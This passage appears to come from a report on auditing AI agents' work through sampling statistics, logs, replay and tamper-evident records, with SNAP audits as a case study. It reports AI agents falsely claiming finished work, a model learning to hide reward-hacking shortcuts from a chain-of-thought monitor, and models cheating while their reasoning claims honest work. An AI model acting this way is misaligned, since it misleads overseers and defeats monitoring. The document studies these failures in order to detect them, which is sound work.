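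## Measuring the error rate from a random sample

An organisation can have people examine a few hundred reports chosen at random to estimate how many wrong reports have passed its checks. The estimate covers every report that could have been chosen, including those nobody reads.

Suppose staff check 300 of the invented organisation's 100,000 reports and find them all correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) explains that checking some outputs can't by itself determine what the unread ones are like, so the other 99,700 reports could in principle all be wrong. But if staff chose the 300 at random, with every report equally likely to be selected, they would hardly ever find all 300 correct unless nearly all the reports were correct. This argument fails if they picked the 300 shortest reports or the first 300 to arrive.

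### Acceptance sampling in factories and audits

Manufacturers faced a similar problem a century ago with goods they couldn't inspect one by one. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, considered a producer who submits a batch of goods and a buyer who must decide whether to accept it. They used probability theory to design an inspection plan that would keep out poor batches at the lowest cost, a method called *acceptance sampling*. Their later paper, *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941), gave inspectors in the Bell telephone system ready-made plans.

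The US military used acceptance sampling to test bullets during the Second World War, according to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* Testing a bullet destroys it, so the military couldn't test them all, but testing none would have risked failures in battle. The organisation can't read every report its AI agents produce either, although reading a report doesn't destroy it.

Financial auditors test samples of a company's transactions. In one common method, monetary-unit sampling, every dollar in the accounts has the same chance of selection, so a $50,000 invoice is 100 times as likely to be in the sample as a $500 one. An organisation could sample its agents' reports this way if some reports affect much larger sums than others.

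### What a clean sample establishes

If a share *p* of all reports is wrong, a report drawn at random is correct with probability 1 − *p*. The probability that *n* such reports are all correct is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

This probability falls as *p* rises. To find the highest error rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set the probability to 5% and solve for *p*. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

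*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the *rule of three*, an organisation that checks 300 random reports and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true rate were 1% or more, at most about 5% of such samples would contain no errors.

A rate just under 1% still allows almost 1,000 wrong reports in 100,000. Ruling out lower rates takes far more reading:

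| Clean reports in the sample | Error rate ruled out | Wrong reports still possible in 100,000 | Reading time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Above about 10% | 10,000 | 5 hours |
| 300 | Above about 1% | 1,000 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% | 100 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | Above about 0.01% | 10 | 5,000 hours |

About 26,000 clean reports would be enough for the last row if the batch held 100,000, because the sample would be a large part of the batch. The times are too low, since a reference label takes much longer than a ten-minute reading.

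Auditors use the same factor of 3. If a ledger totals $10 million and the auditor can tolerate overstatements of up to $200,000, the sample needs 150 randomly selected dollars (3 × 10,000,000 / 200,000). If the invoices containing those dollars are all correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that the total overstatement is below $200,000.

Most samples will contain some errors. If 6 of the 300 reports are wrong, the best estimate is 2%, but the 95% range runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. The *standard error*, which measures how far estimates from random samples typically fall from the true value, is

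√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With an error rate of 2%, the standard error here is about 0.8 percentage points. Reducing it to half a point takes 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005², or 784, labels. The size of the whole batch hardly affects this number, so 784 labels would be enough to estimate the error rate of a million reports about as precisely.

### Passing or rejecting a whole batch

An organisation may want to use the sample to make a decision as well as an estimate. For example, it could release each month's reports only if a sample of 300 contains no errors. This rule protects well against bad batches, since a batch with 2% of its reports wrong passes only 0.2% of the time. But it also rejects 45% of batches in which only 0.2% of the reports are wrong.

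Inspectors call the chance of accepting a bad batch the *consumer's risk* and the chance of rejecting a good one the *producer's risk*, concepts that ASQ, a professional society for quality specialists, traces to Dodge and colleagues at Bell Laboratories. Allowing a few errors in the sample lowers the producer's risk but raises the consumer's. A larger sample can reduce both. The table shows how often a batch passes under three rules:

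| True error rate | No errors in 300 | At most 2 errors in 300 | At most 4 errors in 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 55% | 98% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 42% | 28% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 6% | 0.7% |

When the true error rate is 1%, the first rule rejects 95% of batches, but the other two could easily accept or reject a batch. The organisation therefore has to decide which batches it most needs to accept and which it most needs to reject, and choose the sample size accordingly. It also needs a plan for rejected batches, such as having people read every report, or finding the cause of the errors and running the agents again.

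### Stratified sampling

*Stratified sampling* divides the outputs into groups, or strata, and draws a random sample from each. It helps most when some groups contain many more errors than others.

In the invented organisation, 5,000 reports concern tangled files, and 20% of those reports are wrong, compared with about 1% of the other 95,000. Dividing the labels optimally between the two groups gives a standard error of half a percentage point with 547 labels, whereas a plain random sample needs 784. About 94 of the 547 labels (17%) should go to the reports on tangled files, although these are only 5% of all reports.

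The organisation then has to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose 19 of the 94 tangled reports are wrong and 5 of the other 453. The overall estimate is

0.05 × 19/94 + 0.95 × 5/453 = 2.1%

Simply dividing the 24 errors by the 547 reports gives 4.4%, which is too high because the sample contains so many tangled files.

An agent's stated confidence can also define the groups, even when the agent is badly overconfident. Choi and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 some 8,000 multiple-choice questions and had it state how likely each answer was to be right. They grouped the answers by confidence and simulated audits in which people checked only 200 of them. They had the full answer key, so they could repeat the simulation 5,000 times and compare each estimate with the true accuracy of 80.5%.

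When each confidence group's share of the labels matched its share of the answers, the estimates had a typical error of 2.46 percentage points. A plain random sample would need about 250 labels to do as well. But when every group received the same number of labels, the typical error rose to 4.56 points, which was worse than using no groups. Most answers fell into a few groups, so dividing the labels equally put too many in the small ones.

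The method works with unreliable confidence scores because it uses them only to sort the answers into groups, and uses human labels to measure each group's accuracy. But the test was also favourable because it used multiple-choice questions, which have undisputed answers, unlike most reports.

### Sequential sampling

With *sequential sampling*, people keep examining reports until the evidence is strong enough for a decision. Dodge and Romig's double sampling is a simple version, in which people take a second sample only if the first is unclear. The statistician Abraham Wald later worked out rules that allow a decision after any item.

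Suppose the organisation wants to tell good batches, with 0.2% errors, from bad ones, with 2%, with at most about a 5% risk of misjudging either kind. Under Wald's method, it can pass a batch after checking 162 reports if none is wrong, or after 290 if one is wrong. It should reject the batch if it finds a second error within the first 93 reports or a third within the first 220. On average, a good batch requires about 200 checks and a bad one about 120. A plan with a fixed sample size would need just over 300 checks for every batch to give the same protection against bad batches.

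The organisation has to set these thresholds before it starts. If staff keep reading until the figures look good, they will sometimes stop during a lucky run, and the usual calculations will overstate how much they have learned.

### Correcting an AI reviewer's pass rate

An AI reviewer can judge all 100,000 reports, so it may seem that nobody needs to take a sample. Its pass rate isn't the share of correct reports, however, because it makes mistakes in both directions. If *s* is the share of correct reports it passes and *a* is the share of wrong reports it passes, then

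pass rate = *s* × accuracy + *a* × (1 − accuracy)

which rearranges to

accuracy = (pass rate − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

Epidemiologists use this correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The invented organisation's reviewer passes 95% of correct reports, 20% of wrong ones, and 93.5% of all reports. The correction gives (0.935 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or 98%, which is the true accuracy.

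But the organisation has to know *s* and *a*, and a small error in *s* can change the result substantially. If it estimates *s* at 0.94 instead of 0.95, the corrected error rate falls from 2% to 0.7%, and at 0.96 it rises to 3.3%. An estimate of 0.93 gives an error rate below zero.

People therefore have to label many reports to measure the reviewer's accuracy precisely. By the formulas of Choi and colleagues, estimating the error rate with this reviewer to a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 3,500 human labels, even if the AI verdicts are free. Having people check a random sample directly takes 784 labels for the same precision. The reviewer is a poor tool for measuring the error rate but a useful filter, since it cuts the error rate among released reports from 2% to 0.43%.

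Collecting those 3,500 labels could take even more work. About 126 of them have to be for wrong reports, and people would need to examine roughly 6,300 random reports to find that many. They can't use only the wrong reports that the reviewer flagged, because the reviewer would then appear to catch every error. Planted errors would be quicker to obtain, but they may be easier or harder for the reviewer to detect than real ones.

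Choi and colleagues tested the correction by having eight models judge one another's answers to the text questions. It needed fewer human labels than direct checking in only 6 of the 56 pairings. In a second test, with questions that included images, it didn't reduce the number of labels needed in any pairing.

A judge that was usually right did not always reduce the number of labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5's answers, but the correction needed about four times as many labels as direct checking. The correction did best when GPT-5.5 judged Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. In that pairing, direct checking needed 45% more labels than the correction. These figures exclude the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to label.

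### Combining AI verdicts with human labels

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of an AI reviewer by starting from human labels and using its verdicts to refine the estimate. When the reviewer only passes or flags reports, a version of the method works as follows:

1. The reviewer judges all 100,000 reports, passing 93.5% and flagging 6.5%.
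2. People label a random sample without regard to the verdicts.
3. The organisation calculates the error rate separately for the passed and flagged reports in the sample.
4. It weights these two rates by 93.5% and 6.5%.

The fourth step reduces the effect of chance on the estimated error rate. Flagged reports are much more likely to be wrong, so without this step, a sample that happened to include too many of them would make the error rate look too high.

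Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for the reduction in human labels from a closely related method. If direct checking takes *n* human labels and the correlation between AI verdicts and human labels is *ρ*, the number of human labels needed approaches *n*(1 − *ρ*²) as the number of AI verdicts grows. For this reviewer, *ρ*² is about 0.18, so the method needs about 640 labels instead of 784. This is far fewer than 3,500, but only a modest reduction from direct checking.

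The saving is modest because errors are rare. Even with a catch rate of 80%, only a quarter of the flagged reports are wrong, so the verdicts predict human labels poorly. The saving is larger in one of Kim's examples, where *ρ*² is 0.70 and 65 human ratings combined with 2,000 AI ratings give an estimate as precise as 200 human ratings alone. The organisation can't know *ρ*² in advance, so it has to estimate it from a pilot sample.

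Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit applies to the invented organisation, whose reviewer gives the right verdict on 94.7% of reports while its agents get 98% right. The organisation would still need at least 392 human labels, compared with 784 for a direct check. The limit is most relevant to the newest models, since an organisation may have no better model to judge them.

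The proof concerns labels from a plain random sample. The organisation can reduce labelling further by using the verdicts to choose which reports people label, as in stratified sampling. It would reach the same half-point standard error with 317 labels, 100 from the flagged reports and 217 from the passed ones. But the 217 passed reports would contain only about one error on average. Many samples would contain none, and the organisation would then underestimate both the error rate and the uncertainty of its estimate. Labelling a few hundred more passed reports would make the estimate more reliable.

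### How SNAP measures its errors

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP, helps low-income households in the United States buy food. State agencies decide who is eligible and how much each household receives. Federal officials do not review every decision, so the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) uses random samples to estimate how much money the states pay incorrectly.

Each month, states draw a random sample of the households receiving SNAP benefits. State auditors re-examine each sampled household's file, interview the household again and collect new information, then work out what the household should have received (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*).

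These reviews are much more thorough than the original decisions, and more expensive. States reviewed 45,467 cases in fiscal year 2023, out of a caseload of 22.2 million households, according to *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* by Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026). They estimate that the reviews cost about $100 million a year, or roughly $2,200 per case.

The sampling rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sampling*, require a complete list of the households subject to review, each with an equal or known chance of selection. The state can't replace a household once it is in the sample. States also draw a separate sample of refused and terminated cases, because a sample of households that receive benefits contains no wrongful refusals. An organisation that uses AI agents needs a similar second sample if its checks hold back or reject some of the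 agents' work.

USDA then checks the state reviewers by re-examining some of their cases. USDA's *SNAP Quality Control* puts the share at about half, while Bauer and Schanzenbach put it at about a third. A formula in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of State agency program performance* uses the second review to correct the first:

*y*′ = *y* + *b*(*X* − *x*)

For overpayments, *y* is the average federal reviewers find in the cases they re-examine, *x* is the state's average for the same cases, and *X* is the state's average for its full sample. The coefficient *b* measures how closely federal findings follow state findings. Suppose federal reviewers find an average overpayment of $20 where the state found $15, the state's average for its full sample is $16, and *b* is 0.9. The corrected average is 20 + 0.9 × (16 − 15), or $20.90. This correction resembles prediction-powered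 inference, with the state reviewers in place of the AI reviewer.

The national payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, according to USDA (2026). It counts overpayments and underpayments together as a share of the money paid, so it doesn't mean that 10.62% of households received the wrong amount. The rate leaves out wrongful refusals and errors below a threshold, which was $58 for fiscal year 2026.

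From October 2027, a state's error rate will determine what share of the cost of benefits it pays. A state will pay nothing if its rate is below 6%, 5% of the cost if its rate is at least 6% but below 8%, 10% if it is at least 8% but below 10%, and 15% if it is 10% or higher, with a temporary exception for some states with very high rates. Bauer and Schanzenbach object that the samples are too small for this. The average standard error for a state is about 1.1 percentage points, so a typical 95% confidence interval is more than four points wide, while the middle bands are each two points wide. A state with an estimated rate of 8.5% would pay twice the share of one with 7.1%, although chance could easily explain the difference.

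An older penalty, still in force, allows for this uncertainty. A state is liable only if, for at least the second year in a row, there is a 95% probability that its rate exceeds 105% of the national rate. An organisation that ties a contract or a manager's bonus to a measured error rate could use a similar margin.

### How states biased their samples

In fiscal year 2013, SNAP reported an error rate of 3.2%, the lowest in its history. State employees carried out the first review, even though their states could receive bonuses for low or much-improved rates and risked penalties for high ones.

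The USDA Office of Inspector General reported in 2015 that all eight states it examined had weakened the process. Consultants had taught reviewers to recheck cases with an apparent error and look for ways to reduce or remove it. In one case, a consultant suggested using more of a household's pay cheques to calculate its average income, which cut the error from $91 to $74. A second look can improve a label, but reviewers did not recheck cases that seemed correct, so here it could only lower the measured error rate.

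Reported error rates in seven of the states fell by an average of 55% between the year before they hired a consultant and the year after. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38% to 1.11%. USDA's nutrition agency objected that the audit hadn't documented other possible reasons for the drops. The inspectors accepted that other factors may have contributed, but found no evidence that better training or computer systems explained such sudden drops.

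Virginia went further, according to the Department of Justice's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*. The state agency admitted telling reviewers to find a reason to drop a case from the sample if they couldn't make the decision "correct". Reviewers objected, and a manager pressured and intimidated them. The Department of Justice says a later settlement with Tennessee was the ninth in the matter and the eighth with a state agency.

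Removing a few cases from a sample can greatly change the measured error rate. Suppose a sample of 1,000 contains 60 errors, and reviewers drop 30 of them. The measured rate falls from 6% to 3.1%, but the sample is almost as large and the calculated margin of error is no wider. Standard errors account for chance variation in which cases are sampled, not for cases that someone removes afterwards.

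USDA found data-quality problems in 42 of 53 state agencies and couldn't calculate a national error rate for fiscal year 2015 (*SNAP Payment Error Rates*). Inspectors wanted USDA to consider having federal staff or an independent third party do all the reviews instead of the states. An organisation that measures its AI agents has the same reason to keep the team that runs them from choosing, labelling or dropping the sampled outputs.

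### Rare, clustered and mislabelled errors

A random sample can easily miss a rare but severe error. If 10 of the 100,000 reports would each cause serious harm, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including even one. A low average error rate therefore doesn't rule out a mistake that could bankrupt a customer. The organisation can sample high-stakes reports more heavily as a separate stratum, or have people read all of them, but only if it can identify those reports in advance.

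Errors often cluster, for example because one office's files use an outdated template. A plain random sample still gives a valid estimate, but staff may prefer to save time by choosing a few offices and reading several reports from each. Reports from the same office are likely to share errors, so each one adds less information. The formula for the effective votes of a panel of AI judges also applies here. With ten reports from each of 30 offices and a correlation of 0.3 between reports from the same office, the sample of 300 gives only as much information as 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 81, independent reports. If all 300 are clean, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3.7% on the error rate, instead of the 1% it would give for 300 independent reports.

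Labelling mistakes can affect the estimated error rate more than chance variation in the sample. If labellers miss half of all errors and find none in a sample of 300, the result shows only that the rate of errors they would notice is below 1%, so the true rate could be almost 2%. False alarms can distort the estimate even more when errors are rare. Labellers who catch 44% of errors and wrongly flag 10% of correct items, like the people who checked AI video scores, would judge about 10.7% of the organisation's reports wrong when the true figure is 2%. More labels from the same people would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 2%.

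The correction for an AI reviewer's pass rate also works for human labellers if the organisation can measure them against a more reliable standard. SNAP's second review, by federal reviewers, provides such a standard, although they can make mistakes too. Gusev and Bernal Neira write that the error rate of AI agents' reviews of research is being actively studied, with only early results so far.

An estimate also applies only to the set of outputs from which the sample was drawn. If the organisation switches its agents to a new model on the 15th of the month, a sample from the first two weeks no longer measures the error rate of what the agents produce. The same is true after a major change to the prompt, or if the agents start receiving harder files. A new model may be better on average and still make errors the old one never made. The organisation needs a new sample after each major change.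 If it uses an AI reviewer's corrected pass rate, it must also remeasure *s* and *a*, because the reviewer may be better or worse at spotting the new model's mistakes.

### From an error rate to one report

A customer who learns that 2% of reports are wrong may reasonably want to know the chance that their own report is wrong. That chance depends on which group of reports the organisation compares their report with. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*.

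Suppose the report concerns a tangled file and the AI reviewer passed it. If the reviewer has the same catch rate and false-alarm rate for all files, the organisation could give any of these figures:

| Group of reports | Number | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% |
| Reports on tangled files | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Reports the reviewer passed | 93,500 | 400 | 0.43% |
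| Reports on tangled files that the reviewer passed | 4,000 | 200 | 5% |

The customer's report belongs to all four groups, and every figure is correct. The last figure is the most informative because it uses both facts about the report. But the organisation may know other facts, such as the customer's language, the age of the file or which office sent it, and each could change the figure again.

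The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but narrower classes contain fewer labelled reports. A random sample of 300 would include only about 12 reports on tangled files that the reviewer passed. If all 12 were correct, the organisation could rule out only error rates above about 22%, so it would know less about the group that best matches the customer's report than about its reports as a whole.

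Labelling more reports from that group would improve the estimate, but it would still be an average over reports that differ in unrecorded ways. A group defined by every relevant fact might contain only the customer's own report. Its error rate would be either 0% or 100%, and the organisation could find out which only by checking that report.

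## Logs, sources and the ability to repeat a result

When a customer disputes a report, someone has to find out how the agent produced it, because an average error rate can't settle a dispute about a single report. This is possible only if the organisation kept a record at the time. Software can keep such records for all 100,000 of the invented organisation's reports without anyone reading them.

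### What a useful record contains

Suppose a report dates a payment 3 May, but the customer's file now gives 3 June. The agent may have misread the file, a clerk may have corrected the file afterwards, or the agent may have been instructed to use the invoice date. Each cause needs a different fix, and a good record makes it possible to tell which one occurred.

| What to record | What it helps to establish |
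|---|---|
| Model, exact version and settings | Which other reports the same model wrote, and whether anyone can run it again |
| Instructions and the policy in force | Whether the agent broke its instructions or the instructions were wrong |
| Tool calls and their results | What the agent did, such as opening a file or sending an email |
| Sources, with a copy of each | What information the agent had at the time |
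| Checks and their results | Which errors a check could have caught |
| Approvals | Who approved what, when, and what they saw |

A link to a source isn't enough, because the page or file behind it may change.

The entries also have to be linked to each other and to the finished report. *Clarus* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for coordinating research agents in which each task's record links whoever did the task, the file they submitted, the file's origin, the audit result and the supporting evidence. The evidence includes failed runs, because without them nobody could tell if an agent had run an analysis twenty times and reported only the most favourable result.

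### Records that the agent doesn't write

An agent may end its work with the message "I checked every figure against the customer's file". The software that runs the agent can separately log each file the agent opens. If the customer's file isn't in that log, the message is false. The log has to be stored where the agent can't edit it.

Agents' own accounts of their work can be badly wrong. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a test on 97 scientific workflows in which the best systems completed only 20. In the runs that used Claude Code, with ten different models, three quarters of the failures still ended with a message that the work was complete. Newer models may do better.

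A simple safeguard is to check that the files an agent claims to have produced exist. *VeriLoop* (2026) describes an earlier system, EviBound, whose checks eliminated claims about missing files on eight tasks its designers had written. But a script can pass such a check even if it uses the wrong formula, substitutes made-up data or contradicts its own log. *VeriLoop* therefore ties each reported number to the raw log of a run. If a paper reports an accuracy of 91.4%, some run must have produced that figure.

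It is better to collect this evidence during the work than afterwards. *ScientistOne* (2026) reports an audit of 75 papers that found failures of evidence in every rival system, including invented references and fictional descriptions of methods. It concludes that systems which record evidence as they make each claim produce more verifiable papers than those that reconstruct it later. The comparison favours the researchers' own system, but the reasoning is plausible, because an agent that looks for a source afterwards may find one that fits the claim but was not used to produce it.

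Even a complete system log has gaps. It can show that the agent opened a letter, but not whether the letter affected the recommendation.

### What verifiers can find with logs

According to Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026), David Yanagizawa-Drott of the University of Zurich launched Project APE, which has Claude Code write papers evaluating public policies and has other models review them. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), by Yanagizawa-Drott and Olaf Willner, tested automated verifiers. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that when the verifiers had execution logs, they detected nearly all the execution failures that the researchers had planted, but fewer inconsistencies between a paper and its code.

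This is probably because a failed run tends to leave direct evidence, such as an error message or an empty results file. But if a paper describes excluding people over 65 and the code excludes people over 60, the code still runs and the log looks normal. The verifier has to understand both the paper and the code to notice the difference.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Text* that an auditor needs to both read the code and run it. If a paper reports an accuracy of 0.92, its code may produce that number every time because someone wrote it into the script, which the auditor can discover by reading the code. The code may also match the paper's description but produce only 0.85, and running it would reveal the discrepancy. Shen and colleagues' system reads and runs the code. When rerunning an experiment, it may repair a broken file path but can't change the method, since that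 would test a different experiment.

Often there isn't enough material for such an audit. Shen and colleagues had to exclude 92 of 188 agent-made projects because 79 lacked the data or a trained model, 10 lacked code and 3 lacked the report. They classed these projects as unverifiable, not wrong. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that 83% of research-agent systems release their code but only 38% release traces of their runs and the random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a program's "random" choices. An organisation that runs its own agents can avoid this problem by saving everything from the start.

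### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act or answer. They generate this text in the same way as any other text, and it may not describe what led to the answer, even though it can look like the best record of why the agent did what it did.

Training can widen the gap. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), examines a run in which the training process had access to the model's written reasoning and put direct pressure on it. A shortcut here is a way to score well without doing the task, such as the `return true` code that passed StrongDM's tests.

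The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Over the course of training:

- Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming rarer, when they were probably becoming more common. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. That is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

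Even at the end, almost two thirds of the model's shortcuts appeared in its reasoning. Reading the reasoning is therefore a useful way to find problems, but finding none is much weaker evidence that there are none.

Anthropic has accidentally put similar pressure on its models' written reasoning, usually called chain of thought (CoT). Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that these incidents could make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional, and that later models could inherit the misleading style. It adds that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on reading this reasoning.

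Other kinds of training pressure can also make the reasoning misleading. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that some models learned to cheat while their reasoning described actually solving the problem. This happened when training included a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model's behaviour.

Anthropic treats reasoning transcripts cautiously in its investigations and compares them with other evidence, such as how the model behaves in similar runs. An organisation can more simply check the reasoning against the log of tool calls. If the reasoning includes "I compared the totals and they match", a reviewer can look for that comparison in the log.

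### Repeating a decision after the model changes

An organisation may also want to run the agent again to see whether it reaches the same result. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) examines this for financial firms, which may have to explain a refused loan months later. Han uses the term *verifiability gap* for the difference between the evidence a firm needs to justify a decision and the evidence it has kept. Four studies show how a firm can have this gap even when its usual indicators look good.

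In the first, Han wrote 32 cases about credit, trading, money-laundering alerts and investment portfolios, and ran each three times, with the same instructions, on each of four releases of Claude Opus spanning 185 days. The second release's most common decision matched the first's in every case, but agreement then fell to 29 of 32 cases (90.6%). Every change was to a more cautious decision, for example from "buy" to "hold".

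A firm with access only to the new release can't use it to show how the firm reached its earlier decisions, even though the new decisions may well be better. The cases where the third release differed from the first were also not the same as those where the fourth did, so a firm couldn't tell from the overall match rate which past decisions needed another look.

A provider can also withdraw the controls that make a replay possible. Claude Opus 5, for example, rejects requests that set the *temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. With the temperature at zero, a small model on Han's own computer always repeated its decisions. With neither the temperature nor the seed set, only 83% of runs on average gave the most common decision for their case.

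This may matter less in practice than it seems, because Opus 5 departed from its usual decision in only 1 of 960 runs. In that run, however, it referred a clear credit approval to a person and gave a reasonable-sounding explanation. Han presents the run as proof that repetition isn't guaranteed and doesn't use it to estimate how often decisions change.

The third study used no language models. Han trained two versions of a simple statistical model on real applications for home-equity credit, using the same five variables and the same code. The old version learned from 5,808 records and the new one from 7,745. Both then scored 1,937 other applications. A score of 0.55 or more meant denial, a score from 0.45 up to 0.55 meant referral, and a lower score meant approval.

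The two versions scored almost the same, 0.7901 and 0.7899, on a standard measure of how well a model ranks risky applicants above safe ones. Yet 23 applicants, or 1.2%, received a different decision. The old version gave one of them a score of 0.5580, which led to a denial, and the new version gave 0.5488, which led to a referral. All 23 had scored within about 0.016 of a threshold.

Each version repeated its own decisions perfectly, so testing the current model would have revealed nothing wrong. Han could reproduce that applicant's denial exactly only because the firm had kept the old version. Han then changed one input at a time to confirm that the stated reasons had affected the decision.

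### Repeating an answer without telling cases apart

Han's other two studies vary the number of agents. A few agents read the case and pass reports to others, which pass on their own reports, and the last agent decides.

The second study reused the 32 invented cases. At temperature zero, a single agent and a chain of ten agents each repeated their own decisions perfectly, but they agreed with each other on only 16 cases. Rearranging agents can therefore change a firm's decisions without any change to its written policy, so the record should also include how the agents were arranged.

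Han then left the temperature unset and increased the number of agents from one to fifty. The average share of runs that gave the most common decision fell from 91% with one agent to 75% with five, then recovered to 87.5% with forty. The recovery was misleading, because a system can easily repeat its decisions if it gives every case the same answer. The forty-agent system escalated all eight money-laundering cases, some of which a single agent had cleared.

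To detect this, Han measures how widely the decisions are spread across the available options. If a share *p*<sub>*i*</sub> of cases receives decision *i*, and there are *k* possible decisions, then

differentiation = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub> / ln *k*

The result is 0 if every case gets the same decision and 1 if the decisions are evenly divided. With three options, a system that denies 30 of 32 applications and refers the other two scores 0.21.

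The fourth study used 32 real credit applications. The earlier statistical model had denied 12 of them, referred 10 and approved 10. These are some of the results for the smaller of two language models, with five runs per application:

| Agents | Temperature | Average share of runs giving the most common decision | Approve / refer / deny | Differentiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zero | 100% | 32 / 0 / 0 | 0 |
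| 10 | Zero | 98% | 2 / 15 / 15 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Not set | 86% | 32 / 0 / 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Not set | 62% | 0 / 13 / 19 | 0.62 |
| 50 | Not set | 74% | 0 / 2 / 30 | 0.21 |

The system in the first row scored perfectly for repetition, and even its complete records were identical from run to run. It also approved every applicant, including the 12 the statistical model had denied. Those denials weren't necessarily right, but an assessment that never distinguishes between applicants is of no use to a lender.

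Han attributes the loss of differentiation in long chains to the arrangement of agents. The table only partly supports this, because the single agent distinguished nothing and ten agents did much better. The models in the table were also small. Claude Sonnet 5, which Han tested on the invented cases, was more consistent and started with far higher differentiation, but still lost 68% of it with forty agents.

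An organisation that tests whether its agents repeat their answers should therefore include cases that plainly call for different ones.

### What to keep for a replay

Han recommends keeping an *executable evidence bundle* for each decision. It contains the model, the exact data that tools returned, the temperature and seed, the messages between agents and the policy thresholds in force. The tool data matter because the same database query may return a different result six months later. If a provider won't release its model, a firm can run an open model on its own computers or give the agent less authority. Han also wants firms to reapprove an agent whenever its model or arrangement changes.

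A single missing record can make it impossible to fully reconstruct what a chain of agents did. Suppose each report passes through ten steps, and the system saves each step's record 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten records are saved is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90%, so about 9,600 of the invented organisation's 100,000 reports would be missing at least one record.

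A successful replay doesn't show that the decision was right, because an agent that misread 3 June as 3 May could make the same mistake again.

### Signatures and tamper-evident logs

Records are less useful if someone can quietly alter them after a complaint. A *tamper-evident log* makes alterations detectable by using a *hash*, a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. Changing even one character of the data produces a completely different hash. Each entry's hash also depends on the hash of the entry before it:

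*h*<sub>*n*</sub> = hash(entry *n*, *h*<sub>*n*−1</sub>)

If each log entry's hash is calculated from the entry and the previous hash, changing one entry invalidates its hash and every hash after it. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the organisation should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider who keeps a copy. Even then, the log won't show events that the system never recorded.

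A *digital signature* lets people outside the organisation check where a file came from. The best-known standard for this is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe and Microsoft. It works roughly as follows:

1. The software that creates a file writes a *manifest*, a list of statements about the file's origin, such as which program made it, whether that program used AI and what edits followed.
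2. It adds a hash of the file's content.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate links the key to a company or product.
4. The recipient's software checks the signature and recalculates the hash. If anyone has changed the content or the manifest since the signing, the check fails.

A valid signature shows that whoever held the key signed this exact file. It doesn't show that the statements in the manifest are true, let alone those in the report. If the invented organisation signs the report with the wrong payment date, the signature is still valid.

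A report that arrives without credentials may still be genuine, because many websites strip them when someone uploads a file, and screenshots don't preserve them. The recipient can ask the organisation for the original file or its hash and compare it with the copy they received.

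## Finding errors after release and answering for them

After AI review, 400 wrong reports from the invented organisation still reach customers each month. The organisation can correct a report only if someone notices the error, and it may have to pay for the harm the report does in the meantime.

### How errors come to light

Some errors surface when a customer complains, a tribunal overturns a decision on appeal, or an outsider reads the output closely. In software, a team may undo a change it has already released, and Anthropic counts such reversals for code its agents write.

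In 2025, Deloitte Australia released a report that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The consultancy had a contract worth about A$440,000 to review a government system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague of his with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside the colleague's field, and the book didn't exist. In October, about three months after the original appeared, Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

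Rudge could spot the invented book because the report was public and the reference happened to be in an area Rudge knew well. A miscalculation based on unpublished data would have been much harder for an outsider to find.

### Why complaints undercount errors

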